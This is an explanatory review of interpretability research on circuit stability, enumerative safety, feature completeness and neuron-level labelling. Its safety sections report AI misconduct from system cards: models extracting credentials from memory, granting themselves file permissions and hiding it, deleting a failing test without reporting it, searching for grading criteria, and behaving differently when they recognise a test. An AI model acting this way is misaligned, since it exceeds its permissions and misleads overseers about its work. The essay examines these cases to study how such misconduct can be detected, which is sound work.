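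To test whether the differences mattered, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the edges found at all five settings and added those found at only one. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on the words for which the search had selected the extra edges, and by 73 points on the others. Adding the same number of random edges raised it by 1 point. The extra edges therefore help with copying in general. Across the five models, they were 81% to 97% as useful at the other settings as at their own.

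The edges common to all five settings are not enough for full accuracy, particularly in the larger models (last column of the table). In the four larger models, the edges found at three or more settings recover nearly all of the missing accuracy. This is consistent with a network that has several interchangeable routes. Each search would keep some of them, so few edges would appear in every circuit, but most circuits would share enough edges to do the task.

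The researchers also replaced each model's internal activity on one prompt with its activity on another prompt whose words differed in frequency. In the four larger models, the output followed the inserted activity at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as when the word frequencies matched.

To check that these tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules, in which the first token determined whether to copy from the prompt or recall a memorised answer. Six of the models learned both rules and used separate parts for them. In those six, circuits for the same rule overlapped by 79%, compared with 21% for circuits for different rules, and the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

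Source-level evaluation can hide how many valid circuits there are. Suppose a head has 50 outgoing edges and the search selects two of them. Edge-level evaluation keeps those two and ablates the other 48. Source-level evaluation keeps all 50, because the head is the source of at least one selected edge. It therefore gives the same score to circuits that differ only in which of the head's edges they select, as long as they select at least one.

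Source-level evaluation also overstates the accuracy of incomplete circuits. For the edges found at all five settings, it gave an accuracy 22 percentage points higher than edge-level evaluation in the smallest model and 85 points higher in the largest, so a circuit that could barely do the task looked nearly perfect. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend reporting edge-level results, testing each circuit on the other sets of prompts, and keeping the edges that most of several searches select.

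They acknowledge several limits:

- They studied one family of models and varied only word frequency. Their second task, subject–verb agreement, also gave different circuits that worked at other frequencies, but they ran fewer tests on it.
- Most of the circuits came from one search method. A check with gradient estimates, which selected largely different edges, also found no consistent advantage for a circuit on its own set of words.
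- The search kept or removed an edge at all token positions together, so a mechanism for rare words could still exist at particular positions, as well as inside a single head or MLP.
- The models they built with two known mechanisms were small and artificial, so they do not show that the tests would detect competing mechanisms in an ordinary language model.

The variety also has more than one explanation. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the search is unstable and that several different circuits can each do the task, but they do not claim to have shown that the model contains independent routes that could take over from one another. Two circuits may differ in many edges and still depend on the same few essential ones, in which case ablating those edges would disable both. The researchers say that only ablating several of the circuits would give specific evidence of independent routes.

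## Whether a complete list of features could show that a model is safe

An exhaustive search would take an enormous amount of computation and might return thousands of explanations for one behaviour. Some safety researchers want one anyway, because testing a model on a million prompts shows only how it behaves on those prompts. They want to know that it will not deceive its users on any prompt. Under a proposal called enumerative safety, researchers would support such a claim by listing every feature in the model, checking each one, and concluding that the model cannot do something if no feature supports it.

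In *Interpretability* (2021), Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, divided possible safety failures into known and unknown problems and wanted auditors to be able to catch the unknown ones. Behavioural tests usually check for problems that someone has already imagined, but a complete list of features would also include the features behind unanticipated problems.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al.) develops the idea and treats listing all the features as equivalent to undoing superposition. Once researchers know every feature's direction, they can, with high probability, rewrite the model's activity as that of a larger network with one neuron per feature. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) presents the same idea as a long-term goal and calls it vague and highly speculative.

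The argument needs five premises:

1. The model computes with features, so a list of them leaves out nothing that affects its behaviour.
2. Researchers can complete the list.
3. Researchers can recognise a dangerous feature.
4. Features that are harmless separately do not combine into something dangerous.
5. The conclusion holds on inputs that nobody has tested.

If each premise had an independent 80% chance of being true, all five would hold only about a third of the time.

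### Knowledge that no feature holds

There is good evidence that models represent many concepts as directions. For example, when Lindsey and colleagues replaced Claude 3.5 Haiku's "Texas" features with features for California, its answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. Enumerative safety depends on a much stronger claim, the strong feature hypothesis, that everything the model computes passes through such directions and that each one has a meaning people can understand. Finding more features does not show that the model computes with nothing else.

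The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that a system can have knowledge that no part of it explicitly represents. A chess program may prefer one move to another because its search found that the move leads to better positions. An engineer could find where the program records its choice, but the program doesn't need to record the reason anywhere. Bacteria behave in ways that promote their reproduction without representing it as a goal. A model might likewise mislead people through the combined effect of many small habits, and a search for a "deception" feature would then find nothing.

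Other computations may use features that have no meaning outside the model. If a model repeats some internal step five times, it may need a feature that counts the repetitions. The count may not correspond to any word or topic, so a researcher reading the passages where the feature is most active might not see anything they have in common.

A longer list would not necessarily solve this. Suppose a model represents coloured shapes with three colour features and three shape features. A large enough dictionary might list nine coloured shapes instead, without showing that the model combines colour and shape. At the extreme, a dictionary could reconstruct its training data perfectly by having an entry for every example, without explaining how the model represents any of them.

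A defender of enumerative safety can reply that only some of the model's computations need to be explicit. Olah suggests that we may care only about "deliberate" failures, though he says it is very unclear how to define them. To deceive someone deliberately, a model plausibly has to represent both the truth and the intended false impression, so the relevant features should exist. This is a reasonable guess, but it weakens the guarantee, which would not cover harm that arises from an accumulation of habits.

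### Features too rare to list

Dictionaries miss rare concepts, and they may miss a very large number of them. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Olah discusses a dictionary of 13 million features that included some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods. The model could also answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections there. He reasons that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, which suggests the model has at least a hundred times as many features as the dictionary, or more than a billion.

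Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives a similar figure in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He writes that the company found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but that even a small model may have a billion or more concepts. On those figures, the company found about 3% of the concepts.

Olah uses "dark matter" to describe features too rare to find, while Engels and colleagues use the term for the whole reconstruction error. He thinks these features could be the vast majority of a model's features, and that it may be effectively impossible to find any that are rarer than some limit. He leaves open whether a new kind of dictionary learning could be efficient enough to find them.

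His estimate assumes that everything a model can recall has its own feature. If the model instead represents a coffee shop as a combination of features for coffee, a street and a neighbourhood, there may be far fewer features to find. But then the list would not show which combinations the model has learned, and one of those might encode dangerous knowledge.

Olah also notes that rare features matter less because they are uncommon. This holds for average performance, which training optimises, but safety researchers worry more about the worst case. A feature that is active once in a billion words could control what the model does in an unusual emergency.

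A commenter on Neel Nanda's *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) suggests a way to avoid needing a complete list. Researchers who understand 99.9% of a model could run only that part. This would remove any deceptive mechanism in the remaining 0.1%, replacing an unknown risk with a measurable loss of performance.

The loss is currently large. The replacement model that Ameisen and colleagues built matched the original's most likely next token on only half of their test prompts. Others in the same discussion doubt that researchers understand the features well enough for this. One says that existing explanations account for perhaps 20% to 50% of even the tiny parts they address. Another points out that a feature's exact strength can carry information that its label leaves out. For example, later layers could respond differently to a strength of 2.31 than to one of 2.37,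 even though the label is the same.

### Recognising a dangerous feature

A model that can summarise a detective novel needs features for lying. Elhage and colleagues therefore suggest checking how a model uses its deception features, for example that none of them takes part in certain circuits, rather than checking that it has none. Researchers would then need to list what the features do as well as the features themselves, and the list of what they do is much longer. The 4,065 features Kendiukhov traced in one layer of Geneformer had about 1.39 million measured edges.

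Labels describe features only loosely. Researchers at Anthropic distinguish a feature's specificity, the chance that a concept is present when the feature is active, from its sensitivity, the chance that the feature is active when the concept is present. Specificity is easier to measure, because researchers can read the passages on which the feature is active. To estimate sensitivity, the team had Claude rate how relevant each of several concepts was to 160,000 snippets of text, then checked whether the matching features were active on the relevant snippets. They found that the labels did not describe the features perfectly, and saw some evidence that several features together represent a broad topic.

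Safety checks depend on a feature's sensitivity, the share of relevant cases in which it is active. Suppose a "deception" feature is active only when the model is being deceptive, but on just 40% of those occasions. Every passage a reviewer reads where the feature is active would fit the label, but a monitor based on the feature would miss 60% of the deception.

A feature's effect can also differ from what its label suggests. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes an early version that lacked the credentials to finish a coding task and tried to extract them from another program's memory. When researchers suppressed a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code", the model stopped considering the memory search and used ordinary methods. Amplifying the feature also reduced the searching, because the model called the task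 unsafe and refused to continue.

The researchers think this feature represents both the unsafe action and a negative attitude towards it. In some other settings, moderate amplification made bad behaviour more common, while stronger amplification led mainly to refusals. A developer who removed every feature with an alarming label might therefore remove part of what makes the model refuse.

A complete list could also be too long for people to check. If a model has a billion features, a person checking one per minute without a break would need about 1,900 years. An AI system could check the features much faster, but if it wrongly flagged one harmless feature in a thousand, people would have a million false alarms to review. Olah also asks whether developers should trust one AI system to audit another. He worries that interpretability might then fail in the same situations as other safety methods.

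He hopes that organisation among the features will make the work manageable. Many features seem to form families, such as one in which each feature represents a particular word in a particular language. If that family covered 10,000 words in 50 languages, a reviewer could describe all 500,000 features with one rule. The rule would help researchers understand what the model does in general, but a reviewer who checked only the rule would miss a dangerous exception within the family.

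### Harmless features that combine

Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, worries that neurons that look harmless individually could be dangerous in combination. In October 2026, the Hindustan Times reported his response to an essay by Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, who argues that most neurons have one main meaning. In Nanda's example, a neuron that recognises pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks, but a reviewer who understood both neurons perfectly would approve both.

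One reply is that some later part of the model must respond to the combination. If that part is a feature, a complete list would include it, and the reviewer could see what it does. The case of the missing credentials gives this some support. Searching files, reading source code and inspecting running programs are all routine in software work, but a feature related to security risks and data leaks was active when the model first inspected a running program and grew stronger during the memory search. The model seems to have had a single feature for what made the sequence dangerous.

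The reply doesn't work if the parts combine only in the output. In the arithmetic that Nikankin and colleagues studied, many narrow rules each add to the scores of possible answers, and the right answer gets the highest total score. No later feature needs to represent the combination. A harmful answer could arise in the same way.

Combinations can also develop over time. A language model runs once for each token it writes, and an agent may run thousands of times while it saves notes and carries out commands. Part of a plan could be in those notes rather than in the model's internal activity, so a list of features would not show it. Monitoring what the model writes and does would be a better way to find such a plan.

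Most combinations are probably harmless. Ma and colleagues removed features one at a time and could predict from the results most of the effects of removing several together. But their results concern the typical case, and a safety guarantee has to cover exceptions. If only one pair in a trillion were dangerous, the 578 trillion pairs of features in Claude 3 Sonnet's largest dictionary would include 578 dangerous ones.

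### Inputs that nobody has tested

Enumerative safety is most attractive for inputs that testers have never tried. Olah notes that machine learning usually deals with average performance on a known distribution of inputs, while safety depends on the worst case on unfamiliar ones. A model's weights are the same for every input, and so are the transcoder overlaps that Dunefsky and colleagues use. Two features with no direct link on ordinary text therefore do not gain one on a strange prompt.

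But the dictionary comes from a sample of text and may describe the model badly on other inputs. It did so on the scrambled malware request that Ameisen and colleagues could not fully trace, and attackers have good reason to use inputs like that. Elhage and colleagues similarly say that understanding a model on one narrow kind of input at a time is unlikely to be enough for claims about safety.

A proof could cover inputs that nobody has run. Hadad and colleagues give such proofs, but only for inputs close to a chosen image and circuits of at most about 66 parts in small image classifiers. Adolfi and colleagues show that many circuit problems covering all possible inputs have no fast general method unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is wrong.

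Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview show why the gap between tested and untested inputs matters. The system card uses an activation verbalizer, a model trained to describe another model's internal activity in words. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, 7.6% of Mythos Preview's turns showed signs that it recognised a test, and 9.4% were ambiguous. In most of the clear cases, it did not mention the test in its written output. In about 2,700 turns of ordinary coding work inside the company, the rate was about 0.3%.

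Recognising a test can change how the model behaves. When researchers suppressed directions associated with test awareness in an earlier version, bad behaviour rose moderately, with the largest increase in cooperation with people trying to misuse the model. A model may therefore behave better in tests than elsewhere, which is a strong reason to look inside it. However, the verbalizer can invent details, and Anthropic found that its results agreed only weakly with those of a second method for detecting test awareness.

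### Finding a problem and ruling one out

A search that covers a small part of a model can still find a problem, because one clear case is enough. *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, an April 2026 news report in Transformer, describes an early version of Mythos Preview that inserted code to give itself permission to edit a file, then removed the code and described the removal as tidying. Features for "strategic manipulation" and "concealment" were active at the time.

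To rule out a problem, researchers would need to show that it is absent everywhere. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has some dangerous mechanism, and a search never raises a false alarm. The table shows how much confidence an empty search provides:

| Chance that the search would catch the mechanism | Chance that the mechanism exists if the search finds nothing |
|---|---|
| 3% | 9.7% |
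| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

The first row uses the share of features suggested by Amodei's figures, and assumes that the search would recognise a dangerous feature and that such a feature is as likely as any other to be in the dictionary. Similarly, the earlier calculation for samples showed that a researcher has to examine 95% of the neurons to rule out a single dangerous one with 95% confidence. A search aimed at likely problems can do much better than 3%, but nobody knows how much better it would do on problems that researchers have not anticipated.

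Amodei wants a check that is very likely to find a wide range of problems, such as tendencies to deceive or seek power, but he doesn't require a complete list of features. He compares the check to an MRI scan, which helps doctors diagnose many diseases without ruling out every disease. Developers would repeat it as they train the model, as doctors rescan a patient to see whether a treatment is working. He argues that behavioural tests are a poor way to detect deception because they resemble asking people whether they are terrorists. He expects interpretability to become a reliable diagnostic tool within five to ten years, and Anthropic's goal is to detect "most model problems" reliably by 2027.

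His main evidence from practice is an exercise in which a red team planted a flaw in a model and several blue teams tried to identify it. Multiple blue teams succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. This is good evidence that the tools can help find a flaw. However, the blue teams knew there was one, so the exercise did not test whether they could correctly declare a model free of flaws. That would require including models with no planted flaw and others with flaws the blue teams did not expect.

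Nanda once believed that interpretability could provide highly reliable protection against deceptive AI, meaning something like a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. He now thinks that neither interpretability nor behavioural testing is likely to provide this for systems much smarter than people. He agrees that a capable model could tell testers whatever they want to hear, but objects when people reject behavioural tests for that reason and overlook interpretability's own errors. He is not very confident that both methods will fall short, partly because large numbers of advanced AI systems might one day do the research, including inspecting every feature in detail.

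He therefore sees interpretability as one safeguard among several. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he calls for a "portfolio" of methods that each add some confidence. Suppose behavioural tests catch 60% of dangerous models, and monitoring the models' written reasoning catches half of the rest. Together they miss 20%. A feature search that catches 30% of those lowers the share missed to 14%, but one that catches only models the other methods would have caught adds nothing. How much a feature search helps depends on whether it fails in different situations from the other methods, which is why Olah's worry about AI auditors matters here too.

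### Feature searches in published safety assessments

For its published assessment of Mythos Preview, Anthropic trained an SAE on a single layer, about two thirds of the way through the model. Researchers then identified features for concepts chosen in advance, including deception, unsafe behaviour, distress and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). They added notable features they came across while studying individual cases.

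They regularly sampled transcripts from training and flagged any in which a feature's peak strength was in the top 1% relative to a reference set. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and removed those in which the feature was active for an innocent reason, such as the model reading about deception or writing fiction. People then reviewed the most worrying groups. The filtering matters because a team that monitored 100 independent features this way would flag about 63% of ordinary transcripts.

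The search, Anthropic's first at this scale, found real problems. In one transcript, the model searched the computer's files for the criteria that would determine its score. In another, it emptied files because it had no tool for deleting them, while a feature for guilt over wrongdoing was active. Anthropic thought this could cause problems in training, because rewarding the model for ignoring a restriction it represents as morally important could encourage worse behaviour elsewhere.

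This is a long way from checking every feature. One layer cannot show everything the model computes, and a list of concepts chosen in advance is best at finding problems researchers already have in mind. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) also compared the model's internal representations at different stages of training. This comparison can draw attention to changes that nobody predicted, but not to a problem that was there from the start.

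The Mythos Preview card also describes a failed search for a feature. The model had instructions to make five failing tests pass without modifying the test files. Its solution broke another test, so it deleted that test's file and did not mention this in its report. The activation verbalizer described concern about grading on about 10% of the tokens. An SAE feature for knowingly breaking rules was active, but the researchers found no feature for awareness of being graded. They trust the verbalizer in this case and suspect that the SAE was too small to learn one. If they are right, someone who relied on the list of features would have wrongly concluded that the model was not thinking about the grader.

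Later documents use the same methods to support positive findings. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions while pursuing a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate it is aware that these actions break the rules.

Claims that something is absent rest on broader evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) calls it "very unlikely" that the company's models have severe, pervasive misalignment (pursuing aims their developers did not intend) that the company has not discovered. The report bases this on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the particular training these models received, and the alignment assessment, a broad set of tests of the models' behaviour and aims. Another of Anthropic's risk reports lists "exploratory interpretability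 investigations" as one of at least six kinds of evidence for the single claim that the model could not have undermined the assessment.

Each of the four arguments in the August report supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they support a stronger conclusion, but how much stronger depends on how independent they are. Confidence in earlier models presumably came partly from earlier assessments of the same kind, so a type of misalignment that those assessments consistently missed would weaken at least two of the arguments.

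During 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Its September system card refers to the August report's discussion of this change and attributes it to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), a commentary on a later system card, notes that Anthropic considers the argument from the alignment assessment weaker for its newest model because the model is more capable. Anthropic keeps its overall conclusion because it considers the other arguments sufficient.

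## Whether to map the whole network or study one question at a time

Researchers who don't expect interpretability to prove a model safe disagree about what to study next. Some want to map a whole network by labeling every part and tracing how the parts connect, then use the map to answer questions about deception or false answers. Others start with one such question, look only at the parts that seem relevant, and use whatever method works best.

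### Why a full map might be easier than a partial one

The most discussed recent argument for a full map is *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Nick Cammarata of Goodfire that appeared on 15 October 2026 and prompted Nanda's worry about harmless neurons combining. Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can study a network's own neurons without first training a dictionary to untangle them.

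If he is right, one gap in coverage mostly closes, because a list of a network's neurons is complete and leaves no reconstruction error, whereas a dictionary can lack a feature. However, the list covers only the MLPs. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, predicts that attention and the residual stream will need other tools.

Researchers turned to dictionaries largely because some neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The best-known one, in the image model InceptionV1, responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, it also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, while rounded shapes lower its activation.

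Cammarata proposes that a neuron starts with one job and then takes on related ones, which he calls recursive generalisation. For example, one language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", then the phrase "do it yourself". Under superposition, by contrast, a network with too few neurons would group concepts arbitrarily.

Cammarata's evidence is strongest for InceptionV1, whose last layer once seemed almost unreadable. He retrained the model with newer architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and judges that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer are now easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small ones had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car where a larger model had several specific ones, rather than the mixtures of unrelated concepts that superposition would predict. This is good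 evidence about one family of image models, though it relies on Cammarata's own judgment of the neurons.

The argument for mapping everything is that each explained neuron limits what its neighbours can mean. Suppose a neuron takes most of its input from 50 earlier ones. If researchers have labelled 10% of the network, they have labels for roughly five of the 50, and many guesses about the neuron's job will fit. If they have labelled 90%, they have labels for roughly 45, and a wrong guess will probably conflict with some of them. The last neurons would then be easier to explain than the first. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, quotes two further points from the essay: larger models have narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise, and a search for "deception" starts from a human concept that the network may divide up differently.

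Méloux and colleagues found thousands of consistent interpretations of one tiny network, which suggests that labels can agree with one another and still be wrong. Training such networks on more tasks reduced the number of interpretations, which favours Cammarata's argument, but those networks had only a handful of neurons.

### How he judged the neurons

Three figures have dominated the discussion of language models:

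| Model | Neurons examined | Criterion | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | All 307,200 | A short description by GPT-4 captures over half the variance in activity | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | Random sample of 500 | One main meaning | About 70% |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Preliminary audits | One main job for each pole | About 90% |

The 2023 criterion comes from *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, which reports that 5,203 neurons met it. The Hindustan Times reported the second figure, which Cammarata reached with the help of modern AI tools. In the Qwen audits, about another 7% of poles had two related functions, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained.

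A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity. In many recent models, a neuron can be strongly active on either side, and the two sides may correspond to different subjects. Counting poles separately raises the score, because a neuron with one role on each side counts as two successes.

Mowshowitz points out that the jump from 1.7% to 90% compares results from different kinds of tests. The 2023 test measured how well a sentence predicts a neuron's activity, while the later ones measured whether the neuron has one main subject. A neuron that fires strongly for the Titanic and weakly for steam engines could fail the 2023 test and pass the later ones. The two GPT-2 XL figures are at least for the same model, and with a sample of 500 neurons, the 70% has a sampling error of only about four points either way. But the tools and the criterion both changed, so we can't tell how much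 each contributed. Scoring the new descriptions by the 2023 criterion would separate the two effects.

Cammarata acknowledges that his percentages depend on how many weak activations he counts and on what he treats as one thing, such as whether similar idioms in two languages count as one. In small samples he examined more closely, counting only strong activations, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. He also attributes some apparent mixtures to the tools. The Titanic neuron seemed to have unrelated functions because the tool examined only the preceding text, but the neuron was often detecting that "boat" came next.

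### What counts as one meaning

IBTimes UK reports that Nanda found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks Cammarata is too loose about what counts as a single meaning, and several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him.

Whether the "do it yourself" neuron has one job or two depends on the definition. Cammarata counts one because he can describe how each offshoot grew from the last. A stricter reader would count two, a letter pattern and a phrase about household repairs. Someone looking for a link between two subjects can usually find one, so a claimed meaning should also predict something new. Another of Cammarata's examples does this better. The neuron fired mostly on "pr" but also on seemingly random strings in web addresses, and when he decoded the strings, he found "pr" words in them.

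A label can also be correct but leave out most of what a neuron does. Ryan Greenblatt, Nanda and other researchers discussed this in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a dialogue from the early days of dictionary learning. If a model has many neurons that fire on French text, they can't all do the same thing, so the label "French" doesn't capture how they differ. Nanda, who had studied such a neuron, agreed that there were several and that some mattered far more than others.

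Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried to answer such objections with measurements in Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and grouped each neuron's firings into "modes" according to which earlier neurons drove it and which later ones used its output. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect, but some were genuinely polysemantic.

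AI agents then wrote descriptions of the neurons, and the researchers tested them in several ways:

- **Detection.** Given a description, another model judged whether the neuron would fire in a passage, with 95% accuracy when the alternative was random text. This is a fairly easy test, since the description "ships" would separate passages about the Titanic from random ones.
- **Simulation.** A model used the description to predict the neuron's strong activations token by token. Inserting the predictions recovered 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, as a share of the most that the test could recover.
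- **Writing new text.** A model used the description to write passages that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text. This is good evidence that the description names a real trigger, but the neuron may have others.

These tests mostly concern strong activations, but many weak ones could together form a distributed mechanism. The researchers checked this by ablating the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on every run, which raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Because they removed the weak activations together, the test would have detected a large joint effect on ordinary text. However, a rare behaviour could depend on the weak activations without noticeably changing the average error.

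Similarly, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as SAE features do, and that about 100 neurons were enough to control its behaviour on a grammar task.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, studied both what makes a neuron fire and what it contributes to the output in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active for two unrelated inputs, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. In both cases, it promotes the word "John". In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers, which should make a map of the whole network easier to assemble.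 Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts.

Sceptics outside the big labs were harsher about the essay. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. That figure doesn't necessarily contradict Cammarata's 90%, because a researcher could name every neuron's main subject and still be unable to explain how the neurons together produce an answer.

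### The case for working on one question

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has moved away from ambitious reverse engineering. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), the team recommends choosing a problem that matters for the safe development of advanced AI, finding a measurable proxy task, and judging progress by results on that task. It advises researchers to start with simple methods, such as prompting the model, reading its written reasoning or training a probe, and to use complicated ones only when those fail. The team thinks more researchers should work this way, but doesn't say that everyone should abandon reverse engineering.

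The team changed its approach partly because of its own experience with dictionaries. In 2025 it tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. An ordinary linear probe on the model's activations worked almost perfectly, even on kinds of prompt absent from its training data. Probes that used a few SAE features did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar prompts. Probes trained on the SAE's reconstruction also did worse than those trained on the original activations, so the reconstruction error probably contained some of the useful information.

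The benchmark *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) gave similar results. Prompting was the best way to steer a model towards a concept, simple methods that compare average activations were best at detecting one, and SAEs were not competitive at either. The steering result may be unfair to SAEs, because the benchmark chose features by their labels, which Arad and colleagues' results suggest is a poor way to find features that steer. But Astral Codex Ten also says that feature maps have mostly failed to beat simpler methods at practical tasks such as lie detection.

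Greenblatt and other sceptics in the 2023 dialogue had already asked for such comparisons. They thought interpretability was worth some investment, but saw no plausible account of how it would let people audit a model for deception. They also argued that partial explanations may miss what matters most.

Their argument uses a measure called loss explained, where loss is a model's prediction error. Suppose a model's loss rises from 2.00 to 2.10 when a researcher replaces one head with its average output. If the loss is only 2.05 when the researcher instead replaces the head with a program that follows the proposed explanation, the explanation accounts for half of the head's effect on loss. For a whole model, the baseline is a crude predictor, such as one that guesses each word by its overall frequency.

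On that scale, GPT-2 small is most of the way to GPT-4, since knowing basic grammar removes much of the loss. An explanation of 90% of GPT-4's performance might therefore cover only what much weaker models can also do. The sceptics estimated that explaining less than about 98% of GPT-4's performance would account for no more than GPT-3.5 can do, and argued that explanations of large models should cover about 99%. One of the best explanations then available, for an attention head in GPT-2 small that suppresses copying, recovered 77% of the head's effect, and a more specific version recovered 30% to 40%.

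Nanda replied that an explanation can be useful without being complete. He thought the important differences between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 might lie in a few places that researchers could study directly. He also pointed out that an ablation can push a model into unusual states, so some of the unexplained loss may come from the ablation itself.

Goodfire's 2.9% increase in loss shows how much of the model's performance depends on strong activations, which the experiment kept at their true values. It is little evidence of how much the descriptions explain, though it can look close to the 99% bar. If the model's loss were 2.0 and the baseline's 7.0, a 2.9% increase would be about 0.06, or 1.2% of the gap between them. Replacing many neurons at once with simulations based on their descriptions would measure how much the descriptions explain, and the errors might add up.

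Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared neurons with other methods on practical tasks, choosing the neurons by what made them fire and what they contributed to the output. The neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but better than keyword searches. They steered models about as well as trained methods and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. Because the neurons need no labelled examples, they may be most useful for problems where nobody has collected examples yet.

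### Models built to be readable

Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on weight-sparse models, defends the goal of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). He compares it to a debugger, which lets a programmer watch a program run instead of guessing from what it prints. Scheming and an honest mistake, for example, may produce the same output, and only the model's internal mechanism would distinguish them. He also expects mechanistic explanations to carry over better to new situations than methods fitted to one task.

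His own approach changes the model to make it easier to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues trained small transformers on Python code while forcing almost all the weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. For each of a set of simple tasks, they then removed as many parts of the model as they could without hurting performance on it.

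One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. In the circuit for this task, early neurons produced one signal for the presence of a quotation mark and another for its kind. A later attention head used the first signal to find the opening mark and copied the second to the end of the text, where it determined the answer. Across the tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar prediction error.

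Weight-sparse models need roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of equal ability, and Gao and colleagues could not scale them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable. Larger models did give a better trade-off between ability and readability. Even in a model of this kind, Marin-Llobet and Heimer found no single short description for most of the weights. A readable small model also doesn't explain an existing large one. Gao and colleagues tried to address this by training sparse models to match the internal activity of ordinary ones, but their results were preliminary.

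### Labelling by AI agents

People could not label a full map of a large model by hand, so the case for attempting one depends heavily on AI. In 2023, GPT-4 wrote descriptions of neurons from examples of their activity. The agents that Tigges and colleagues used could also run experiments and revise their descriptions.

The *Neuron Persona Library* shows that a simple test can already be automated for every MLP neuron in a model. It pushed each of the 442,368 MLP neurons in Qwen3-8B up and then down, asked the model "Who are you?" each time, and used Claude Haiku 5.5 to classify the replies. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, about 4%, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI, such as a smallpox virus.

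This is exhaustive in one sense, but it covers only one question. The pushes were often larger than the model's normal activity at that layer, so they show what a neuron can do when pushed hard, which may differ from what it normally does. No person has checked the labels. A rerun of 580 clear cases, with the prompts grouped differently for processing, gave the same result in 536.

Better models may do more than label features. The Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* describes experiments from November 2026 in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra examined another model's weights and worked out that it played the video game Pong. Astra also fixed a known bug in a small language model by editing its weights, which raised the model's score on a mathematics test sixfold. The models Astra examined were thousands of times smaller than Astra. Fazl Barez of Oxford, who was not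 involved, thinks Astra could do this only because its training included earlier experiments by people.

Automation makes labelling easier, but the labels can still be wrong. If an agent mislabelled 5% of the neurons in Qwen3-8B, the map would contain about 22,000 errors. Some would conflict with neighbouring labels, as Cammarata expects, and the agent could correct them. Others might fit well enough to go unnoticed, especially if the same model wrote the neighbouring labels and made the same kind of mistake in them. Testing combinations of neurons would still take far more work than labelling single ones.

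### What evidence each side would accept

Cammarata's claim about superposition can be tested directly. The circuit that first persuaded him and Chris Olah seemed to store a car feature across unrelated dog neurons, but he now says that no later neuron reads the feature back out. As far as he knows, nobody has published a circuit that does both. One clear example from a modern language model would count against his claim, and many would undermine it. Judging more neurons by his criterion would not answer Nanda, who objects to the criterion itself.

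Gao wants small circuits that still do their task after researchers ablate the rest of the model, while DeepMind's team wants a method to beat simpler ones on a task that matters. A result can meet one standard without meeting the other. The quotation-mark circuit convincingly explains how a model does a task that needs no new solution. A probe that catches harmful requests is useful but, as Astral Codex Ten notes, reveals very little about how the model works.

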